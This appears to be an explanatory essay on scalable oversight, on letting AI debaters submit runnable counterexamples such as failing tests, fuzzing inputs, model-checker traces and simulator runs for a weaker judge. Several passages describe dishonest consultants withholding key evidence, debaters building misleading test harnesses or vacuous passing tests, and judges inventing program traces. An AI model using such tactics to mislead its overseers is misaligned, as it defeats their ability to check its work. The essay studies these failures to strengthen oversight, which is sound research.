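# Executable Counterexamples as Evidence in AI Debate: Failing Tests, Fuzzing, Model Checking and Simulation

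## What is an executable counterexample, and how would it enter a debate?

AI debate is a method for overseeing AI systems that are better at a task than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which side is right. When the question is whether an artifact such as a codebase, patch or plan is sound, a debater might present an executable counterexample, which is an input, test or scenario that anyone can run and whose result contradicts a claim about the artifact. In most experiments so far, debaters have backed their claims with quotations from a text, which work poorly as evidence when the flaw lies in how the parts of an artifact fit together.

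### Debate and its usual comparison

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game in which each of two agents tries to maximise its chance of winning. Both agents see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The full case for either place would be a huge tree of points and counterpoints. The judge follows only one branch, but if both agents play well, that branch is evidence about the whole tree.

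The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Where it holds, a debater facing an able opponent does best to tell the truth, and the judge only has to settle the last disputed point, which may be small.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. A single expert argues unopposed for one answer, and the judge asks questions. The expert is assigned the wrong answer half of the time. The setup was meant as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a model may learn to sound right to raters who can't tell whether it is. Human judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with people. In about half of the consultancies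 that judges got wrong, they never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

Part of that gap arises because the comparison uses a weak baseline, a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half of the time, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They also ran open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer it will defend, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) made that their main comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Results also depend on the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found the difference stated in their title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

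### Evidence by quotation

In the best-known debate experiments, the judge cannot see the material that would settle the question. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters, with questions that most readers get wrong if they have only 45 seconds with the text. Only the debaters had read the story. Each of their turns could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the interface highlighted quotations so the judge knew they were verbatim. In debates between people, the judge saw on average only 3.5% of the story.

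In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a program to check quotations. It marks a quotation as verified if it directly matches the source text and unverified otherwise. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Kenton and colleagues gave their debaters and judges a similar tool.

The checking matters because the judge has no other way to verify the hidden text. Irving and colleagues had already considered questions too big to show a human, such as one about a 10-gigapixel image, and proposed that debaters reveal small pieces, but warned that "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". In their example, two debaters can argue about a coin flip forever without the judge learning anything if nobody ever shows the coin.

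A check on wording confirms only that a quote is verbatim. The quote can still mislead if the next paragraph reverses it, and the opponent has to quote that paragraph. This works reasonably well for questions about a story, because the answer is usually found in a few places and the opponent knows where they are.

### A flaw that no single passage contains

A global flaw arises from how the parts of an artifact work together and can't be seen in any single part.

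An online shop might run on two programs. The checkout service sends the payment service a request to charge a customer's card, and sends it again if no reply arrives within 2 seconds. The payment service can take up to 3 seconds to reply and does not detect repeats, so two requests produce two charges. Each program passes its own tests. The checkout tests use a stand-in for the payment service that either replies immediately, so there is no retry, or loses the request, so retrying is correct. The payment tests send one request, wait up to 3 seconds and find one charge. But if the real payment service takes 2.5 seconds to reply, the checkout service sends a second request at 2 seconds, and the payment service processes both and charges the customer twice.

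AWS's *Timeouts retries and backoff with jitter* warns that a timeout does not necessarily mean the requested action hasn't happened, and recommends designing services so that a repeated request does no harm. Some payment companies do this. Adyen's *API idempotency* describes a service where a client can resend a payment call after a timeout with a guarantee of a single charge. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) is a draft internet standard for marking a request so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. So the same checkout code is harmless with one payment service and faulty with another, and reading the checkout code alone cannot show which case applies.

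Failures of this kind are common outside textbook examples. Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, studied cross-system interaction failures, in which each system behaves correctly by its own specification (the statement of what it is supposed to do) and the fault comes from a mismatch between them. They attributed 11 of 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon clouds to such failures. The reports often lacked detail, so the count involves some judgment.

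One of their open-source cases closely resembles the double charge. Flink, a data-processing system, asks YARN, which allocates computing resources, for containers to run its jobs in. Flink repeats the request every 500 milliseconds until YARN responds. Large requests take YARN longer than that, so Flink requests all the pending containers again, plus a new batch. In this case the total climbed past 4,000 containers and overloaded YARN. Either project's own tests would tend to miss this fault, because it appears only when the two systems are deployed together.

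A debater could argue for the double charge by quoting the line that sets the 2-second limit and the sentence in the payment service's documentation that allows 3 seconds. This is a decent argument, but it also depends on the payment service not detecting repeats, and no passage shows that such a check is missing. The opponent might quote a function whose name suggests that it checks for duplicates. To find out that this function only handles refunds, the judge would have to trace it through the codebase, and a judge who could do that reliably would have little need for the debate.

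Giving the judge the whole codebase doesn't solve this, because somebody can read every file of the two services and still not see what they do together at 2.5 seconds. Full access does solve it when the hidden material is a story. Bowman, in a talk discussed below, noted that in a long enough debate the debaters end up quoting the entire story, and the judge can then just read it.

### Evidence the judge can run

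In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), Sam Bowman described the debate research that he and his collaborators were doing at New York University and Anthropic. He said debaters should back factual claims with evidence, which could take different forms depending on the task, including links to scientific papers and code "that the human can run and check". According to his slides, evidence in general "should be checkable by the judge", and the judge may decline to settle a debate in which neither side has made a compelling case. The debates whose results he reported all used quotations from stories, so he presented runnable code only as a possibility, without data. He was also thinking of code that demonstrates that something works, whereas a counterexample is code that shows something failing.

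Later experiments have come close. In the coding debates of Elasky and colleagues, one model writes a program for a competitive-programming problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the program is correct. The team's post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a problem that asks for a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. (A node's subtree is the node and everything beneath it.) The program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n, though the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The critic offered the input n = 3, s = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5. This is a real counterexample, but the judge had to trace it through the code by reasoning, without seeing the program run on it.

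In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave some debaters a calculator for grade-school maths questions but gave the judge none, to imitate a gap in ability between debater and judge. Executable evidence instead needs someone on the judge's side who can repeat whatever the debater ran.

For that to be possible the debater has to hand over five things.

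| Part | What it fixes | In the double-charge case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the artifact | Which code or plan the claim is about | One identified release of each service |
| Harness | The code and environment in which the artifact runs | Both services running together with a dummy card network, and a relay that can hold back replies |
| Input | What goes in | One order, with the payment reply held back for 2.5 seconds |
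| Expected result | What should happen if the claim is true | One charge |
| Observed result | What did happen | Two charges |

Without the version, the defender can fix the code and deny that the fault ever existed, or the challenger can use a release from last year. The harness deserves the most suspicion, since a careless or dishonest debater can write one in which almost anything fails. The expected result normally comes from the specification, which here would contain a sentence like "each order results in at most one charge". The test oracle is the rule that compares the expected result with the observed one. If that rule is wrong, the run can fail even though the artifact is fine. Such a run is a false counterexample, and these are common enough to need separate treatment. Stating the observed result commits the debater to a particular failure before anyone repeats the run.

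### Forms it can take

The double-charge run is an integration test: it starts several components together and compares what they jointly do with what they should do.

A fuzzing tool runs the program on a large number of generated inputs, here perhaps orders with random reply delays, and saves the ones that make it fail. The debater then submits one saved input. Rerunning the program on that input takes moments, even if the search took a week.

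A model checker explores the states that can be reached in a formal model of the system, which is usually much simplified. When a stated property fails, the checker returns a trace, the sequence of steps that led to the failure. For the shop, the trace would show the request being sent, the timer expiring, the request being sent again, and the card being charged twice.

A simulator run suits plans that nobody wants to test for real, such as a schedule for moving patients out of a hospital. The simulator runs the plan in a model of the world, and the observed result might be eleven patients at a door with no ambulance. As with the model checker, the failure happens inside a model, so the debater has to provide the model along with the artifact, and the opponent can dispute how well the model matches reality.

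### A minimal protocol

Adding a run to the game of Irving and colleagues takes five steps.

1. **Claim.** The first debater names an exact version of the artifact and states something about it that a run could contradict. "The checkout system is well designed" won't do. "No order is ever charged twice" will.
2. **Challenge.** The second debater submits all five parts of a counterexample and points to the sentence in the specification that the expected result comes from.
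3. **Rerun.** A neutral party that neither debater controls, most simply an isolated machine with a fixed procedure, runs the submission and records what happens. If the failure depends on timing, it runs the test several times and reports how often it failed.
4. **Reply.** The first debater concedes the point or disputes the run. It may attack the harness or the expected result, and it may submit a run of its own, which goes through the same rerun.
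5. **Verdict.** The judge reads the exchange with the neutral record beside it and decides whether the claim stands.

The rerun serves the same purpose as the program that checked quotations for Khan and colleagues. It confirms that the evidence is what the debater says it is, so the judge can ignore any reported run that the neutral party failed to reproduce. Neither check shows whether the evidence is fair.

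This is why the protocol includes a reply. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the later speeches from their debates made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy. That may not hold for executable counterexamples, because their critics' objections were short and in words, and a harness gives the defender far more to object to. In the shop example, the first debater might answer that every request in production passes through a gateway that discards duplicates, and that the challenger's harness left the gateway out. If so, the two charges did occur in the test, but the claim still stands. The second debater can then add the gateway and submit the test again.

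A debate could use a stricter rule for the verdict, letting the judge rule against a claim only on the basis of a reproduced run. This would follow the protocol in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), where a person questions a single model and acceptance depends only on checks that the model's claims have passed. The stricter rule would work well for the double charge, but it would exclude every sound objection that nobody can turn into a run, so the version above also lets the judge weigh the arguments.

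## What does a failing run prove, and what must the judge still decide?

A failing run refutes a claim only if the claim covers the case that was run. Write D for the set of inputs that the artifact has to handle, P(x) for the result it produces on input x, and S(x, y) for the statement that y is an acceptable result for x under the specification. To call the artifact correct is to claim:

for every x in D, S(x, P(x)) is true.

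One input x₀ refutes this claim if x₀ belongs to D, P produces y₀ on x₀, and S(x₀, y₀) is false. The claim is then false regardless of how the rest of the code behaves, and the judge doesn't need to know why the artifact failed.

In the double-charge case, x₀ is the order plus the 2.5-second delay. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines inputs about this broadly, counting configuration settings and database contents as well as what the tester types in. If the result depends on timing that nobody controls, P(x) is a set of possible results and the claim is that all of them are acceptable, so one double charge in a thousand runs still refutes "no order is ever charged twice".

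### What passing runs show

No such shortcut exists for showing that a program is correct. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a multiplier in his university's computer that took two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that a programmer can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception, which is that a function with finitely many inputs is correct if it passes a test on every one of them. Two services that exchange messages with arbitrary delays can't be tested exhaustively in this way.

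Testing the parts one by one helps less than it seems to. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability about p^N. For 100 components at 99% each, that is roughly 37%. The estimate also leaves out faults in how components interact, as in the shop, where both services work properly on their own.

So the challenger can finish with one failing run, while the defender has to argue from how the code works. In another note, *Structured programming*, Dijkstra drew the same conclusion for programmers generally, that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text. When the artifact is sound, the judge still has to read the defender's argument.

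Some passing runs provide no evidence that the code is correct. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) concerns assertions that read the faulty state and still return true because the expected value changes with the fault. The shop's defender might submit a test that counts the payments in the payment service's own log and checks that the card network recorded the same number. After a double charge, both show two, so the test passes. A judge can guard against this by having the neutral party insert a double charge and rerun the defender's test to see whether it fails.

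### What lies between the run and the verdict

The neutral party's record shows only that some copy of the code, in some harness, produced an output that some rule rejected, which is less than the challenger needs. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, point out that the fault behind a failed assertion may lie in the test, the implementation, the environment or someone's reading of the requirement. For the double charge, the judge must still answer these questions.

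| Question | What a program can settle | What the judge has to read or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the disputed version? | Whether the code that ran matches the code named in the claim, byte for byte | Nothing, if the claim names an exact version |
| Must the shop cope with this input? | Whether the order passes the shop's own validity checks | Whether the payment service may take 2.5 seconds to reply |
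| Does the harness behave like the real setting? | Whether the failure persists when production components replace the stand-ins | Whether the remaining differences could matter |
| Was one charge required? | Whether the quoted sentence appears in the specification | Whether the test counts what the sentence means by a charge |
| Does the failure matter to the debate? | How often it recurs on recorded traffic | Whether a failure of that kind and frequency bears on the question |

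The easiest question is which version the run tested. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) binds every result to one version of the artifact, so no result carries over to another version, however small the difference. Alongside accepted and rejected, it keeps a third verdict, "indeterminate", for cases where nobody can show that the check ran on the intended artifact, for example because it may have picked up an old copy of the code. In a debate, an indeterminate result should lead to a rerun and count for neither side.

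The harness question is harder. The first debater may reply that the real payment provider removes repeated requests and the copy in the harness does not. According to Jarmak's account of retries, this reply succeeds only if the checkout service sends the same identifying key with the retry as with the first request, and the provider reserves that key before it starts charging. A new key would make the retry look like a new purchase.

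Reserving the key matters here because the second request arrives while the first is still being processed. A provider that only looks for completed charges under that key will find none and charge the card again. The judge probably can't tell from a sentence in the provider's documentation about removing duplicates whether the provider reserves the key. A run will show this if the second debater can put the provider's real software, or a test environment that the provider maintains, into the harness and send the two requests again. Further runs like this can replace much of the argument about a harness, but less of it when the harness simulates the physical world, because the debaters can't swap a simulated hospital for the real one.

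*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, a tool for finding unintended effects of code changes, which illustrates how much a program can check before anyone has to exercise judgment. Testora generates tests and runs them on the software before and after a change. If both versions stop with an error, it discards the test, since the test probably misused the software (in the notation above, the input was probably outside D). If the outputs differ, it runs the test again on both versions and drops any difference that disappears. It then deletes lines from the end of the test for as long as the difference remains, and checks that the difference still appears in the latest version of the project. Finally, a language model decides whether the developers intended the remaining differences.

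The shop's specification includes the sentence "each order results in at most one charge", but the test may count charges differently. Card payments often take two steps, a reservation of the amount and then the actual transfer. If the dummy card network counts the reservation as a charge, it may report two charges for a customer who paid once. A program can't easily detect this mismatch, because the quoted sentence is genuine and the run reproduces. The judge has to notice that "charge" means one thing in the specification and another in the test.

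The judge must also decide how much the failure matters to the question under debate. A confirmed double charge refutes the claim that "no order is ever charged twice", but it may not be reason enough to delay the shop's opening on Monday. That depends on how often replies take longer than 2 seconds and whether somebody refunds the second charge. If the first debater had claimed instead that "fewer than one order in a million is charged twice", one failing run wouldn't refute it. The challenger would need to show a rate of at least one in a million under realistic delays.

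### Which test oracles leave the judge the least to do?

How much the judge must understand about the expected result depends on the test oracle. Barr and colleagues measure test oracles against the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete.

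When a run fails, the only property of the oracle that matters is completeness, meaning that it accepts all correct behaviour. Anything a complete oracle rejects must be wrong. So a challenger does well to pick a lenient oracle that lets much faulty behaviour through but is almost never wrong when it rejects something.

A crash or a memory error is the clearest example. Barr and colleagues call the rule behind it an implicit oracle because it rests on general knowledge, such as that a program should not write outside its own memory, rather than on a specification. Fuzzing tools rely on this rule because it applies to nearly every input. The judge still has to check that the input was legitimate. In rare cases, a crash may also be the desired behaviour, as in systems designed to find crashes.

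Crash oracles miss many faults. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes that they can miss faults that make a program do the wrong thing without stopping, as when the shop charges a card twice. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) distinguishes triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if it makes the program behave differently from a correct one, but detects it only if the test also fails for the right reason. A fuzzing tool that tried random reply delays and looked only for crashes would trigger the double charge many times without detecting it.

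The judge has a little more to decide when a program disagrees with a trusted version, such as an earlier release or another team's program for the same job. Suppose last month's checkout service waited 5 seconds before retrying. The challenger runs the same order with the same delay on both releases and gets one charge from the old release and two from the new. The judge can see that the behavior changed but must still decide whether the change was intended.

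Pradel gives two cases from scipy, a Python library for scientific computing. In one, a change that was only supposed to add support for more types of array introduced a bug, and a function for estimating entropy returned 2.5285 instead of 2.3588. In the other, a function's result went from 3.4076059644443806 to 3.40760596444438 after a change that the developers had described as improving its precision. The developers' descriptions of the changes distinguish the two cases. The size of the difference is also a hint here, but it won't always be. Comparing a release with an older version also misses any fault that both share. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026) makes this criticism of tools that record a program's current behaviour as the expected result.

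Metamorphic testing compares several runs of the same program and checks a relation that should hold between them. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program p that computes eˣ. A tester who doesn't know the value of e to the power 0.3 can still check that p(0.3) × p(−0.3) equals 1, apart from rounding error. In the shop, the number of charges for an order should likewise not depend on how quickly the payment service replies. If a 0.5-second delay leads to one charge and a 2.5-second delay leads to two, at least one of the runs is wrong, and the judge can conclude this without deciding how many charges an order should have.

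The judge does have to accept the relation, including its limits. Liang and colleagues warn that a plausible relation can be invalid for inputs that break an unstated condition. For example, if the shop cancels any order whose payment takes longer than 30 seconds, the number of charges should drop to zero beyond that point, so a challenger who used a 40-second delay would have shown nothing.

When a test's assertion comes from a written specification, the judge has to compare the specification's wording with the rule in the test. Liang and colleagues illustrate the risk of a mismatch with a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test might expect records with equal keys to come out in a particular order, and so fail code that meets the requirement, which doesn't specify that order. According to Barr and colleagues, specifications also go out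 of date quickly and tend to be abstract, so matching them to a program's concrete output can take some interpretation.

The judge has the most left to decide when an assertion comes from a debater's own reading of a vague request. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that occurs more than once. Either debater can write a test that the other's reading fails, and neither test shows that the code is wrong. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, had five language models write checks from plain-language requirements for ten real bugs. All five got one bug entirely right, and all five failed on another.

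This order is rough. A relation from school mathematics may be easier to accept than the output of an old release that nobody has examined, and a precise specification can be easier to apply than either. A challenger can also present the same failure under several oracles. The double charge breaks the sentence in the specification, differs from the behavior of last month's release, and violates the relation between charges and delay. Comparing the run with one where the reply came faster could still convince a judge who is unsure what the specification means by a charge.

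### Does the hard judgment only move into the specification?

A judge who reads a codebase has to work out what the code does and what it should do in every case that might matter. When a failing run has been reproduced, the judge can see what the code did in one case and only has to decide what it should have done there. In the shop example, the judge has to understand that a reply came late, that the checkout service sent its request again, and that the customer should have paid once, but doesn't have to read the rest of the codebase.

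Even a single failing case can be hard to follow. Barr and colleagues note that people take longer to judge arbitrary generated inputs than recognisable ones, and they cite work in which people evaluated test strings faster and more accurately when the strings were readable. They also describe how Pastore and colleagues tried having workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, decide whether test results were right. The approach was feasible, but the problems were hard to present clearly, and the workers needed enough documentation to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. These workers were much like a weak judge, though they had no debaters to explain the case. A challenger should therefore submit one ordinary order with one late reply, even if the search that found the failure used thousands of strange ones.

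A sceptic might object that a failing test leaves the hard part unresolved, because it takes for granted a decision about what the software should do. Lahiri supports the premise that this decision is the hard part, arguing that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

But a judge needs very little of the specification to refute a claim. The sentence "each order results in at most one charge" may be wrong, since the shop might send a large order in two parcels and properly charge for each when it leaves the warehouse. A judge would need to think of that before approving the sentence for all orders, but not when looking at one order with one parcel and two identical charges. The judge can therefore reach the right verdict even with a faulty specification. A judge who reads the code instead of running it has just as much need to know what the code is supposed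 to do.

Some evidence suggests that people find single cases easier to judge. Lahiri reports a controlled study of TiCoder, a system that shows a developer individual tests and asks whether each one matches what they want. It picks inputs on which several candidate programs give different outputs. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" would mean that the user doesn't want repeats. Fifteen professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with the system and 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, and nobody was trying to mislead the developers, as a debater might by choosing a case where intuition is wrong.

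The objection is stronger against passing runs. Lahiri describes a formal specification for the same task of finding shared elements, which expert reviewers had labelled strong. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. An empty result always meets both conditions, so a program that always returned one would have passed every test based on the specification. A defender who relies on passing runs needs the whole specification to be right, and here the expert reviewers missed a gap in it.

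An automated check found it by altering correct outputs and seeing whether the specification still accepted them. So a dispute about a specification can sometimes come down to one concrete case too: here are two lists that share an element, here is an empty result, and the specification accepts it. (Lahiri calls this gap incompleteness, and uses "sound" and "complete" the opposite way round from Barr and colleagues.)

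The sceptic is right when the request is vague. A run on the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 shows exactly what the program does with that list, but the judge still has to know what the person who requested the program wanted. If the judge is that person, a quick answer settles the matter, and the run was useful because it raised the question. If the judge is a smaller model with only the original request, it can do little more than guess.

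## Do weaker judges decide better when they are shown a run?

Weaker judges probably decide better when they are shown a run, as long as the run is sound, but nobody seems to have tested this in an actual debate. The existing evidence comes from debates in which critics could only describe a counterexample, and from code review, where models read test results and no opponent disputes them. In code review, weak models rarely make mistakes when they see the results of reliable tests, but most of that advantage disappears when another model has to write the tests.

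### Counterexamples argued in words

The debates of Elasky and colleagues come closest to the protocol. In each pairing, the stronger model both wrote the answers and played the critic. The answers were programs for 976 competitive-programming problems, or solutions to the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. The judge saw the full problem and the full answer. Hidden tests, or the hidden target grid, then showed whether its verdict was right.

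Nobody in these debates seems to have been able to run the programs, and Elasky and colleagues remark that an invented trace of the code can look plausible to a judge "that is not actually running the program".

Each judge's score is its macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying correct programs and another for identifying incorrect ones. Accuracy would overrate a judge that accepts every program. If three quarters of the programs are correct, that judge is right 75% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.43 because it never identifies an incorrect program.

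| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking in consultancy | Judge did its own checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
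| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the gain came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. The share of all cases in which they accepted a wrong answer fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share in which they rejected a correct one hardly changed.

The last two columns come from Claude Opus, which read transcripts of correct verdicts and noted whether the judge had done any checking itself. No person has checked those labels, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the fall from 82% to 31% is very large, and when the gpt-oss judge saw only the critic's first statement, the figure was 16%. These judges summarised the critic's objection and weighed it against what the other side had said, whereas the judges in the first three pairings treated it as a claim to check.

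In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critics were also no better than the judge on its own at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judge had little to gain by listening to them. Since both problems occurred in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which one mattered more.

The tree problem mentioned earlier shows how debate can help a judge. Without a critic, the judge traced the three examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, ticked them off in a table, and accepted a program that passes only 4 of 10 hidden tests. When shown the critic's objection, the judge rederived the lower bound and traced n = 3, s = 3 through the code. The program built a tree with a total of 5 instead of the requested 3, so the judge rejected the program. The team's post credits the critic with a concrete failing case, while the paper describes the judge as constructing a new one.

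In another debate, the critic had a good counterexample and lost. The task asked how many points to block on a grid, and for n = 0 the answer is 1, because only the origin needs blocking. The program starts with m = 1, doubles m while it is smaller than n, and prints 4m, so for n = 0 it prints 4. The critic pointed to n = 0. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table in which the program had a special case that printed 1 for n = 0, though the program has no such case, and declared the critic mistaken with 0.99 confidence.

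The critic also wrongly said the program would print 0. A rerun would have shown 4 where the specification requires 1. This would have corrected the critic's mistake and still refuted the program. A judge reading such a record should therefore compare the output with the requirement, and not reject a counterexample merely because the challenger predicted a different incorrect output.

Tracing errors also hurt correct programs. In one debate, a critic simulated a correct program but left out a line that reduces a counter, and concluded that the program returned −1 when it should return 3. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the same trace. In another debate, both debaters rightly agreed that a program was correct. The judge overruled them, citing a bug that a check on the preceding line prevents. It then gave two different outputs for the same example, neither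 of which the program prints.

These disputes were all about what a short program does on one small input, which a computer can check in moments. Critics objected to correct programs in 3.0% to 10.7% of the code debates, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% of the puzzle debates. In the code pairings that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, 65% to 85% of those mistaken objections arose because the critic traced the program incorrectly. Running the program should remove most errors of this kind, but it doesn't prevent the more common mistake, in which the critic endorses a wrong program because it finds no flaw.

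Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on how weak the judge is. When Elasky and colleagues gave the transcripts from the first pairing to a judge as strong as the debaters, its macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while its score in debate stayed at about 0.84, so the gap shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the original judge and a simpler prompt, the gap was 7.3 points. The longer prompt had told the judge to find a concrete failing input before rejecting a program, which seems to have encouraged it to make one up. That instruction would make much more sense for a judge that could run the program.

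In a study that Elasky and Nakasako published in February 2026, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, about the same in 4 and better in 1. Debate did worst in a format where GPT-5-mini wrote two programs for a Python task, two debaters each defended one, and GPT-5-nano judged both. The judge accepted wrong programs 90% of the time after a debate, 39% after consultancy, and 30% when it saw only the programs. When both programs were wrong, its verdicts were right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy.

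Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Seeing both programs fail a test would have given the judge a reason to reject both. But Elasky and colleagues later traced the earlier study's high rate of wrong acceptances to ambiguous task descriptions and faulty tests in the benchmark. If they are right, some of the judge's correct verdicts were scored as wrong, and rerunning the same faulty tests would have repeated the mistake.

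### Reviewers who see the official test results

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied code review without debate, varying only the evidence shown to the reviewer. They collected 411 records of coding agents trying to fix reported problems in real software projects. The reviewer, a smaller or older model than the main agent, read some of the evidence about each patch and then accepted it, rejected it or marked it uncertain. The projects' official tests, which the agents never saw, determined the right answer.

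The main set has 154 records from GPT-5.4, and 101 of them are defective. In 76 of those, the patch leaves out something it should have included. One of these patches was supposed to make a search option in Django, a tool for building websites, reject any value other than True or False. The agent added a check for values "not in (True, False)", which looks right but lets the number 1 through because Python treats 1 as equal to True. A reviewer with the full record of the agent's work was uncertain about the patch, but consistently rejected it when given the test result.

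Reading the patch alone was almost useless for finding such gaps. Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine patches in a first batch. Reading everything the agent had done wasn't much better, and Qwen 2.5 32B caught 17% of the omissions that way.

Guo and colleagues then tried organising the evidence with a program that listed the changed code, the requirements and some possible gaps, without checking whether the gaps were real. For comparison, they gave the same reviewers the official test results. The table shows how six reviewers did on 122 records (90 defective and 32 acceptable) that were not used to design the experiment.

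| Reviewer | Catch rate with unchecked notes | Over-rejection with unchecked notes | Catch rate with official results | Over-rejection with official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

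With unchecked notes, the catch rate and the over-rejection rate are close in every row, so the reviewers were hardly distinguishing good patches from bad ones. Llama rejected acceptable patches slightly more often than defective ones. Larger models did not do consistently better. With the official results, five of the six reviewers caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches, and two of them made no mistakes.

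These figures are an upper bound on how much a run can help a judge, and the benefit in debate is likely to be much smaller. The test results came from the same tests that defined the right answers, and the instructions told reviewers to treat official results as decisive and reject a patch if the relevant tests failed. A perfect score therefore shows that the reviewer read a result and followed it, but not that the reviewer could have noticed a wrong test. A judge has to be able to do that when the test comes from a debater who wants to win.

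Even so, some reviewers misread the test results. In a separate set of 61 correct patches, Llama rejected 10 although the official tests had passed. In one case it said the tests had failed and cited the line saying they had passed. Its input also included the description of the original problem, and Guo and colleagues think it confused the old failure with the new result. All five of its votes on that patch were rejections, so asking again didn't help. The opposite mistake was rarer. Llama and GPT-OSS each accepted one of 137 submissions that contained no change. In its accepting votes, Llama cited a line about passing tests and ignored the line about failing ones.

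Each reviewer received the official results either with or without the unchecked warnings, depending on which version had worked better for it on a first set of 32 records. In the table, only Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B wrongly rejected good patches, and they were also the only two reviewers that received the warnings. The warnings may not be the cause, since these are also different models from the rest. If the warnings did cause the errors, debate could make the problem worse, because debaters' speeches would surround a run with far more distracting text.

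Guo and colleagues conclude that a program should apply a clear test result directly, without asking a small model to read it again. In the debate protocol, the neutral party could then record whether the observed result matched the expected one, and leave the judge to decide whether the input and the expectation were fair.

### When a model has to write the test

Official tests settle the matter because they already exist, but in a dispute about new code somebody has to write the test first. Guo and colleagues built an automatic review procedure to see how much of the benefit would remain without official tests.

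1. It rejects a submission that changes nothing.
2. It rejects a patch that introduces an error detectable without running the program, such as a name that the code uses but never defines.
3. A model reads the problem report and the patch and writes a test. The procedure keeps the test only if it fails on the old code because the requested behaviour is missing. It then runs the test on the patched code, accepting the patch if the test passes and rejecting it if the test fails.
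4. If nothing has settled the case, Llama 3.1 8B reads the evidence and votes five times.

The third step guards against tests that can't show that the patch added anything, such as those that already pass on the old code or fail on it because of a broken setup.

On 121 of the held-out GPT-5.4 records, the procedure caught 76% of defective patches and rejected 66% of acceptable ones. It reached a decision in 89% of cases, and a third of those decisions were wrong. On 59 records from another agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, it caught 80% of defective patches and rejected 67% of acceptable ones.

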